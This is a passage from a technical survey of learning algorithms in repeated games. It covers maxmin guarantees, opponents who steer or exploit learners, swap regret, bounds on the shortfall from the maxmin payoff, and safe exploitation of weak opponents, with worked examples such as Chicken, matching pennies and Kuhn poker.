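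| CMLeS | All players' payoffs and all moves | Nearly the best reply to opponents with limited memory | Nearly 3 |
| NoRA | Its own payoffs | Nearly the best reply to stationary opponents | About 1 |
| M-Qubed | Its own payoffs and all moves | Cooperation with copies of itself, in experiments | At least 1 |

### Opponents who steer the learner

An opponent can also benefit from knowing how the learner learns. In Chicken, for example, each player dares or yields. Each gets 0 if both dare and 2 if both yield. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Yielding guarantees a payoff of at least 1, so v = 1.

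In repeated Chicken, if the opponent always dares, every safe learner must yield in nearly all rounds, because daring too would earn 0. The opponent then gets nearly 4 per round and the learner 1. Powers and colleagues conclude that two safe algorithms can never be in equilibrium in this game, since each player would earn more by always daring instead.

Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan studied such opponents in general in 2019. The opponent's commitment payoff is the most it can get by announcing a mixed strategy if the learner then plays a best reply. Apart from complications with ties, an opponent can get nearly this much from any learner with vanishing regret by playing that mixed strategy every round. Against exponential weights, Exp3 or Hannan's rule, it can sometimes get more by changing its behaviour over time. In the following game, based on one of theirs, the opponent's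 payoff is listed first and the learner's second.

| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent: up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent: down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent gets a positive payoff only if it plays down while the learner plays right. But right is a best reply for the learner only if the opponent plays up at least half of the time, and then the opponent gets at most 0 on average. The opponent's commitment payoff is therefore 0.

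Now suppose the opponent plays up for 5,000 rounds and then down for 5,000. A learner who follows past totals first plays left, whose total reaches 500. After the opponent switches, left loses this lead in 500 rounds, and the learner turns to right, whose total is 0. Middle now gives 1 point per round, but its total is so far below zero after the first half that it recovers only at the very end. The learner therefore plays right for about 4,500 rounds, and the opponent earns about 9,000 points, or 0.9 per round over all 10,000 rounds.

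The learner earns about 0 in total, which is also its maxmin payoff. It has almost no regret, since no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. But it would have earned 4,500 more if it had played middle in every round where it played right. Swap regret measures the gain from such replacements. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that if a learner's average swap regret vanishes, an opponent can earn at most its own commitment payoff per round, plus an amount that also vanishes.

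In 2024, Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and Schneider strengthened the case for low swap regret by considering opponents who know the learner's rule and maximise their own payoff. In the long run, some other rule does at least as well for the learner as exponential weights against every such opponent, and strictly better against some. No rule improves in this way on one whose average swap regret vanishes. In 2025 they and several colleagues found a version of swap regret for a wider class of games, including games with hidden information, that characterises exactly which rules an opponent can't manipulate. These results don't help the learner in Chicken, where the opponent already gets its commitment payoff of 4 by always daring.

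### Is it rational to adopt a learning rule?

If steering raises a player's payoff, a self-interested player may not want to use a standard learning rule. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) measures this incentive to deviate with a rationality ratio. When both players are meant to use the same rule, the ratio is the most that one player can earn by deviating, divided by what that player earns by following the rule. A rule is c-rational if this ratio never exceeds c in any game with positive payoffs, and perfectly rational if c = 1.

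One of their examples has the following payoffs, with the learner's first:

| | Opponent: 1 | Opponent: 2 | Opponent: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner: A | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 7, 2 |
| Learner: B | 5, 30 | 15, 15 | 8, 12 |

Action 1 is the opponent's best choice whatever the learner does. If both players use regret matching, the opponent learns to play action 1 and the learner learns to play A, and they earn 10 and 6 respectively. In simulations by Bajaj and colleagues, an opponent who always played action 2 earned 14.9 against regret matching. One who played action 1 with probability 15% and action 2 with probability 85% earned 17.3.

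The opponent could do even better by playing 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. B is still the learner's best reply, and the opponent earns 27. The learner gets 7, one more than its maxmin payoff of 6, so steering can benefit both players, although the opponent takes most of the gain here. If we raise the payoff of 30 to 300, the opponent earns 243 by steering and still only 10 by following the rule. The ratio between these two earnings has no upper limit as that payoff grows. Bajaj and colleagues prove that neither regret matching nor fictitious play is c-rational for any c.

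Modified versions of the two rules use threats to remove the temptation to depart from them. Each player checks whether the other is following the rule and, on detecting a departure, switches permanently to the strategy that holds the other's payoff as low as possible. The modified fictitious play is perfectly rational if players earn at least as much by following it as they would under punishment, and the modified regret matching meets the same standard with high probability.

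These threats can conflict with safety. In Chicken, the harshest punishment is to dare forever, which limits the opponent to 1. But if the opponent keeps daring too, the punisher earns 0, less than its maxmin payoff of 1. A player following a safe rule would yield, which makes bullying profitable. Punishment also requires information about the opponent's payoffs. Bajaj and colleagues prove that if players can't see each other's payoffs, in some games no rule is c-rational for any c.

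### Many opponents and an equal share

With many opponents, v can be so low that it hardly seems worth guaranteeing. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, consider games such as poker and Mahjong in which all players have the same role and total winnings are fixed. They argue that if n players share a total of C, a good player should average at least C/n.

Their example is a vote among three players with two options. If all choose the same option, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the player in the minority loses 1 and each of the other two gains 1/2. An equal share is 0, but v is −1/2, because two opponents who always agree can leave the learner alone half the time. We can extend the game to n players. If one player is alone in their choice, that player loses (n − 1)/2 and each of the others gains 1/2. Otherwise everyone gets 0. An equal share is still 0, but v is −(n − 1)/4,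 or −2.5 with eleven players.

Ge and colleagues prove that no strategy guarantees an equal share in every such game if the opponents may play differently from one another, even when their strategies are fixed and independent. An equal share also can't be guaranteed if all opponents use the same strategy but can change it freely. In the vote, for example, both opponents can always choose the option that the learner is less likely to choose.

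If all opponents use the same fixed strategy, exponential weights come within order 1/√T of an equal share, because in a symmetric game at least one action earns an equal share or more against them. If the strategy changes, copying another player's previous move secures an expected average within (V + 1)/T of an equal share, where V is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any action's expected payoff from one round to the next. This works because the copier uses the opponents' strategy one round late, and a player who uses the same strategy as everyone else gets an equal share on average. But copying isn't safe. If both opponents in the vote switch options every round and always choose the same one, the copier is alone in every round after the first and loses 1 each time, twice the expected loss of a player who tosses a coin.

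Assuming that all opponents use the same strategy is a reasonable approximation when a site assigns players to tables at random. The learner then faces nearly the same odds as if every opponent used the population's average strategy. With 10,000 players, four-player tables and payoffs between −1 and 1, the expected payoffs in the two cases differ by at most 0.0008.

Ge and colleagues also tested self-play, which trains a program against copies of itself and is used in leading poker and Mahjong programs. In the vote, the two opponents chose the second option 51% of the time. Exponential weights always learned to choose it too and earned about 0.01 per round. The self-play methods settled on the first option in 42% to 52% of runs, and in those runs they lost about 0.01 per round. In a game with 30 players, the self-play methods lost 12.67 per round on average, while exponential weights won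 1.

An equal share is a reasonable goal on such a site, but it can't replace v as a guarantee. Crandall and Goodrich likewise note that v is the highest expected payoff a player can secure without cooperation or compromise from the others. A guarantee of more than v has to rely on an assumption about the opponents, such as a short memory or a common strategy, and the learner can't ensure that the assumption holds. The learner can still pursue a higher goal while the results are good and return to a maxmin strategy when they are not, as MetaStrategy and the corrected CMLeS do.

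## 1995 to 2026: how small the total shortfall can be, and what can be gained at little risk

A learner's total payoff can fall further and further below vT even as its average payoff approaches v. If its average over T rounds is v − 1/√T, it is 100 points short after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 points short after a million. The expected shortfall is never more than the expected regret, so it is at most of order √T for Exp3 and other rules with regret of that order, though some learners can do much better.

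### Why the shortfall can grow more slowly than regret

A player who tosses a fair coin in every round of matching pennies has no expected shortfall, but the player's expected regret grows like √T if the opponent also tosses a fair coin. This is because the best action in hindsight benefits from chance imbalances in the opponent's moves, while v does not depend on those moves.

In *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) prove that in every zero-sum game with two actions per player and a unique equilibrium in which both players mix, an opponent can force regret of order √T on any learner, even one who knows the payoff table. They also show that causing regret does not always harm the learner. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can cause a low-regret learner regret of order √T while losing to it an amount proportional to T.

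A player who knows the game can avoid any expected shortfall, so the only unavoidable shortfall comes from having to learn the payoffs. It can be small if payoffs are fixed and moves are visible, as with R-max in matching pennies. If payoffs are partly random, however, the learner must observe each combination of actions many times, and the opponent influences which combinations occur.

### Choosing from a list of possible games

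Shimkin and Shwartz (1995), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Strategies in Repeated Games. Part I*, consider a learner that has a finite list of games, one of which is the true game, and knows each game's distribution of payoffs for every combination of actions. The learner sees its own payoffs and the opponent's moves. The opponent knows the true game and can play in any way.

One obvious strategy, playing the maxmin strategy of the game that makes the observations most likely, can fail even when the opponent has no influence on the payoffs. Suppose action A gives 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Action B gives 1 with probability 0.2 in a poor game and 0.8 in a rich one, and 0 otherwise, so v is 0.5 in the poor game and 0.8 in the rich one. The learner starts by assuming that the game is rich and plays B. If B gives 0, which is four times as likely in the poor game as in the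 rich one, the learner switches to A. A's payoffs have the same distribution in both games, so the learner never switches back. If the game is rich, this happens in the first round with probability 0.2, and the learner then gets an average of 0.3 less than v in every later round.

The learner can get stuck only on a game whose maxmin payoff is too low. Shimkin and Shwartz therefore favour games with high maxmin payoffs:

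1. In round t, keep every game whose likelihood is at least 1/K_t times the highest likelihood, where K_t is slightly larger than t, such as t^1.1.
2. Of these games, assume the one with the highest maxmin payoff and play its maxmin strategy.

In the example, the learner keeps trying B until the poor game is more than K_t times as likely as the rich one. If the game is poor, this takes about 13 tries over 10,000 rounds and 18 over a million. Each try adds 0.3 points to the shortfall on average, for a total of about 4 points over 10,000 rounds and 5.5 over a million.

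The same reasoning works against an opponent. Suppose the learner wrongly assumes a game whose maxmin payoff is at least the true v. The learner can earn less than v on average only if its payoffs are distributed differently from what this game predicts, and then they are evidence against the game. An opponent can hide this evidence by choosing a move that looks the same in both games, but the learner then earns at least v. Evidence of order ln K_T is enough to reject a wrong game, so the shortfall is of order ln T. The expected number of rounds in which the true game is missing from the candidates is finite, because the sum of 1/K_t is finite.

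The shortfall can stay bounded if, in each game on the list, the maxmin strategy always either earns more than v or produces evidence against every game with a higher maxmin payoff. In the example, it would be enough for A to yield 1 with probability 0.6 in the rich game and 0.5 in the poor one, because the learner could then tell the games apart while playing A. Without such a condition, no strategy can in general guarantee a shortfall that grows more slowly than ln T. The sequel, *Asymptotically efficient adaptive strategies in repeated games. (2). Asymptotic optimality* (1996), establishes a limit on long-run performance and constructs strategies that reach it.

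Shimkin and Shwartz cite a 1972 result by Shmuel Zamir showing that, if players can't observe payoffs, the average payoff in general can't approach v faster than 1/√T.

### Optimistic estimates of an unknown table

A learner without such a list has to consider every possible payoff table, including tables that differ only slightly. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) studies a learner that sees the opponent's moves and its own noisy payoffs. For each entry of the table, the learner takes the average observed payoff and adds a margin for uncertainty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of that entry. It then plays a maxmin strategy for this optimistic table.

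As with R-max, the learner can fall short of v only by as much as it overestimates the entries that actually occur, and each occurrence reduces the margin for that entry. With m actions for the learner and k for the opponent, adding up the margins gives

expected shortfall ≤ 1 + 2√(mkT ln(2mkT²))

The bound holds against any opponent, and the only feature of the game it depends on is how many actions each player has. With two actions each and 10,000 rounds, it is about 1,800, whereas the bound for Exp3, which doesn't need to see the opponent's moves, is 310. But in experiments on random games, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that their optimistic methods did better than Exp3.

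Drawing a plausible table at random can be much worse than using an optimistic one. In one of their examples, the learner chooses a column and the opponent a row:

| | Learner: column 1 | Learner: column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent: row 1 | r | 0 |
| Opponent: row 2 | 0 | −1 |

The learner initially gives r = 1 and r = −1 equal probability. The true value is 1, so column 1 guarantees 0. The opponent knows that r = 1 and always plays row 2, so the learner never observes r. In half of the rounds the learner draws r = −1 and mixes the columns evenly, so it loses an average of 1/4 per round, or about 2,500 points in 10,000 rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues leave open whether random draws work better when both players have the same information.

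### Using the opponent's moves to correct the strategy

Maiti and colleagues asked whether the √T order was really necessary for a fixed payoff table. They found that exponential weights, optimistic tables and maxmin play based on the average observed table can all fall short by that order, even when each player has only two actions. One of their examples shows why:

| | Opponent: left | Opponent: right |
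|---|---|---|
| Learner: top | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Learner: bottom | 0 | 1 |

The maxmin strategy plays top with probability 2/3, and v = 1/2. If the learner plays top with probability 2/3 + e, its expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.75e against left and 0.5 − 0.75e against right. After t observations of the table, a typical error e is of order 1/√t. An opponent who knows the sign of e can exploit the error in every round, and the losses over T rounds add up to order √T.

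A learner using exponential weights has a different problem. If the opponent plays left and right with equal probability, top and bottom both earn 1/2 on average, so the learner has no reason to prefer a probability of 2/3 to one of 1/2. The opponent can then favour left by a margin too small for the learner to detect in time.

But the opponent's moves also show the learner how to correct its strategy. If the opponent keeps playing right, the learner should play top less often. Suppose it raises the probability of top by 0.75η after left and lowers it by the same amount after right, where η is a small number. The squared error then changes as follows:

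new e² = old e² − 2η × (expected shortfall in this round) + (0.75η)²

Adding this up over T rounds gives

total expected shortfall ≤ (initial e²)/(2η) + 0.28ηT

Suppose the initial error is 0.01. Over the next 10,000 rounds, a learner that doesn't change its strategy can lose 75 points. The learner that adjusts with η = 1/10,000 loses less than 1. If the opponent keeps playing right, the error changes sign and the adjusting learner starts to earn more than v.

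The real algorithm runs without access to the table, so it uses estimates for the size of each step and keeps the strategy within a small range around the estimated maxmin strategy. It updates the estimates each time the number of rounds doubles. If the shortfall in each period between updates is of order ln T, the total shortfall is of order (ln T)².

This works against any opponent, including one who knows the table and the learner's current probabilities. If the learner sees a noisy version of the entire table after every round, Maiti and colleagues prove the (ln T)² bound for any number of actions. The constant can grow exponentially with the number of actions that the equilibrium uses, although regret in their experiments didn't grow that way with up to 100 actions. If the learner sees only its own payoff and the opponent's move, their bound covers games with two actions per player.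 It is of order

(ln T)/Δ³ + (ln T)²/Δ²

where Δ is the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column. In the example, Δ is 0.5.

### Games with a pure equilibrium

The shortfall can be smaller if the game has a strict pure equilibrium, a pair of actions from which either player would lose by departing alone. Suppose the learner loses at least g per round by departing alone. An opponent can confuse the learner by departing, but a learner who stays with the equilibrium action gains at least some amount h each time the opponent does so.

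*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito et al., 2025) assumes that both players use Tsallis-INF, a version of the INF bandit rule, and that each sees only its own payoff. With two actions per player, regret is then of order (1/g + 1/h) ln T, but this guarantee doesn't cover an arbitrary opponent.

Ito and colleagues prove that a player using Tsallis-INF can keep the shortfall to order (ln T)/(gh) against any opponent. They also prove that a learner who doesn't see the opponent's moves cannot avoid a factor of 1/(gh). When g = h = 0.1, this factor is 100, while 1/g + 1/h is 20.

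If the learner does see the moves, it can build an optimistic table and play the action whose lowest entry is highest. Ito and colleagues show that the learner's shortfall from the pure maxmin payoff is of order ln T in every game. The constant depends on how far each entry lies below that payoff. An entry just below it makes the constant large, because the learner needs many observations to recognise that the entry is too low.

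If the learner can't see the opponent's moves, no rule can achieve a logarithmic shortfall from v in every game. Suppose one action pays 0 and the other pays 0 or −1 depending on the opponent's move, with zero-mean noise added to every payoff. The learner doesn't know which action is which. If the opponent makes the harmful move with probability 1/√T, the actions' average payoffs are too close for the learner to tell them apart reliably, and its shortfall can be of order √T. A learner who sees the moves can compare the actions using only the rounds with the harmful move, where their average payoffs differ by 1.

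### Any number of actions, from payoffs and moves

Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, settles the remaining question by proving that a learner who sees only its own payoff and the opponent's move can achieve a polylogarithmic shortfall in every finite game. The shortfall against any opponent is at most C × (ln(eT))² for every T, where C depends only on the payoff table. The learner needs to know only how many actions each player has.

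The main difficulty is that the opponent decides which of its moves the learner can study, so the learner may know the payoffs against some moves accurately and those against others hardly at all. Zhang's algorithm assumes the highest possible payoff for an entry until it has enough observations. It then looks for a strategy that leaves room for small corrections, and adjusts it after every opposing move, as in the two-action case. The more uncertain an estimate is, the larger its correction can be. If the opponent favours one move for long enough that the errors add up to a substantial loss, the adjustments gain enough to offset it.

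The bound becomes useful only in very long games. With two actions per player and a planned run of 65,536 rounds, the algorithm waits for nearly 5,000 observations of each entry before it uses their average. With payoffs between −1 and 1, this delay alone adds about 40,000 points to the bound on the total shortfall.

The table compares the bounds on the expected shortfall from v against an arbitrary opponent.

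| Result | What the learner observes | Games covered | Order of the shortfall | What the constant depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shimkin and Shwartz | Payoffs and opposing moves | A known finite list | ln T | How easily payoffs distinguish the games |
| O'Donoghue and colleagues | Payoffs and opposing moves | All finite games | √(T ln T) | Numbers of actions |
| Maiti and colleagues | The noisy table and opposing moves | All finite games | (ln T)² | Features of the table and its equilibrium |
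| Maiti and colleagues | Payoffs and opposing moves | Two actions per player | (ln T)² | Differences between entries |
| Ito and colleagues | Payoffs | Strict pure equilibrium | ln T | Losses and gains from departing |
| Zhang | Payoffs and opposing moves | All finite games | (ln T)² | The whole payoff table |

### Staking what the opponent has given away

A player who uses a fixed maxmin strategy has no expected shortfall but may win little from a weak opponent. With a low-regret rule, the player can win much more from that opponent but may have a shortfall of order √T against others.

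In 2015 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied how a learner who knows the game can exploit an opponent's mistakes without risking the maxmin payoff v. Under one of their rules, the learner risks only what it has already gained from those mistakes. It tracks this amount in an account that starts at zero.

1. It considers every mixed strategy that guarantees at least v minus the current balance, and picks the one that should do best against this opponent.
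2. After the round, it calculates the expected payoff of that strategy against the opponent's actual move, subtracts v and adds the result to the account.

The balance can't become negative, because the learner never risks more than the current balance. The final balance is the total expected payoff minus vT, so the total expected payoff is at least vT.

Suppose the opponent in matching pennies has a third move, "edge", against which the learner always receives 1. Whenever the opponent plays edge, the even mix earns 1 instead of 1/2, which adds 1/2 to the account. That is enough for the learner to show heads with certainty once, at the risk of earning 0. If the opponent plays edge in 10% of rounds and heads in the rest, the learner can show heads in every round after the first gift and earn 1 each time, whereas the even mix would average 0.55.

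The account must exclude gains that came from luck. Suppose a learner in ordinary matching pennies wins the first toss and stakes its actual surplus of 1/2 on the second. An opponent who knows the rule can take that surplus back, but nothing makes up for the loss if the learner loses the first toss. The learner's expected total after two rounds would be 0.75, below the guaranteed total of 1.

The rule depends on gifts, which are moves by the opponent that give an equilibrium strategy more than v. Ordinary matching pennies has no gifts, so the balance stays at zero and the learner can't exploit even an opponent who always plays heads. Müller and colleagues also note that Ganzfried and Sandholm don't prove how much their rules win from a weak opponent.

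### Risking one point to win thousands

Müller and colleagues let the learner risk a small fixed amount instead of waiting for gifts. The learner chooses a safe strategy that plays each action with probability at least δ, and sees only its own payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. Over T rounds, its expected total is at most 1 below that of the safe strategy, and its regret is of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors. If the safe strategy is a maxmin strategy, the expected shortfall is therefore at most 1, but the learner must know enough about the game to choose such a strategy.

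Researchers already had rules of this kind for full feedback. The new rule adapts one of them, Phased Aggression, which Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues published in 2008. The new rule mixes the safe strategy with a learning rule similar to Exp3.

1. Set R = √(2T ln A)/δ, and give the learning rule a share of 1/R in the first phase. Play the safe strategy the rest of the time.
2. Estimate the payoffs of all actions from the observed payoffs, as Exp3 does.
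3. If some action's estimated total in the current phase exceeds that of the safe strategy by more than 2R, restart the learning rule and double its share, up to a maximum of 1.

The learning rule's regret in a phase is at most about R, so a learner who gives it a share of 1/R can lose about 1 point compared with the safe strategy. If the phase ends because another action is more than 2R ahead, the learning rule must be about R ahead, so the learner has gained at least 1 point. The learner can then risk 2 points in the second phase, 4 in the third and so on. In the fourth phase, for example, it risks 8 points after gaining at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so its net risk is still 1.

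For 10,000 rounds of matching pennies with the even mix as the safe strategy, R is about 235. Against an opponent who always shows heads, each phase lasts about 940 rounds, and after eight phases the learner follows the learning rule alone. The learner earns about 6,400 points, compared with 5,000 for the even mix. Over a million rounds, it earns about 947,000. Its caution loses a large share of the available points early on, but only a small share over a long game.

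The safe strategy must use every action because the learner sees only its own payoffs. If the safe strategy never used some action, every test of that action would add to the learner's loss, even when the tests found nothing. Tor Lattimore proved in 2015 that a learner can't keep its loss against a single safe action bounded and still have vanishing average regret against all the others. A small δ causes a similar problem. Müller and colleagues prove that any rule with a bounded loss against the safe strategy can have regret of order √(T/δ). This is less than their own upper bound of √T/δ, so there may be room for improvement.

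If a maxmin strategy leaves out some actions, the learner can ignore them too. It still risks only a constant amount, but it competes only with the best of the remaining actions. Müller and colleagues tested this over 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Against an opponent who always bluffed with the lowest card, the equilibrium strategy won nothing extra. A standard low-regret rule lost money before it learned to win, while the new rule played cautiously at first and then won at a similar rate.

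### Learning from worst cases

In all of these results, the learner compares its payoff with a guarantee against the worst case. In 2024 Vanessa Kosoy made this comparison part of the bandit problem itself, in work on imprecise bandits. Each action has an unknown set of possible outcome distributions instead of a single distribution. In every round, an adversary may choose any distribution from the set for the learner's action. The value of an action is its lowest expected payoff over the set, and regret is

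T × (highest value of any action) − total payoff

Suppose action A wins with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and action B with probability 0.5. A's value is 0.4 and B's is 0.5, so the benchmark is 0.5 per round. If the adversary lets A win 90% of the time, a learner who plays A has a regret of −0.4 per round and needs to react only if A starts to earn less than 0.5. In a repeated game where the learner chooses among pure actions and the sets contain everything the opponents can do, the benchmark is the pure maxmin payoff. If the learner can also choose mixed strategies as actions, it is v. Kosoy gave an algorithm with a regret bound for certain families of sets with a linear structure.

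Imprecise bandits are part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions. The theory addresses a problem with ordinary Bayesian learning in games. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who choose best replies to their beliefs learn to predict one another and approach a Nash equilibrium, if their priors give positive probability to every set of histories that has positive probability under actual play. Later work by John Nachbar, and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, showed how hard it is for players to meet such conditions while also choosing best replies.

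An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the opponent's behaviour unspecified. In matching pennies, for example, the hypothesis can be that an even mix of heads and tails earns 1/2 on average whatever the opponent does. This is true of every opponent who can't predict the learner's coin flips, so the learner doesn't need a correct theory of how the opponent thinks. To do better than the maxmin payoff v, the learner needs hypotheses that are more specific about the opponent.

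One proposed setting for studying this is a population game, in which each round matches players drawn at random from large populations. If the distribution of the players' past experiences stays constant, each player faces independent draws from the same distribution of opposing moves. Rules that learn best replies to such moves then lead to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in the limit as players' lifetimes grow. It is not known whether the populations settle into such a steady state from most starting points.
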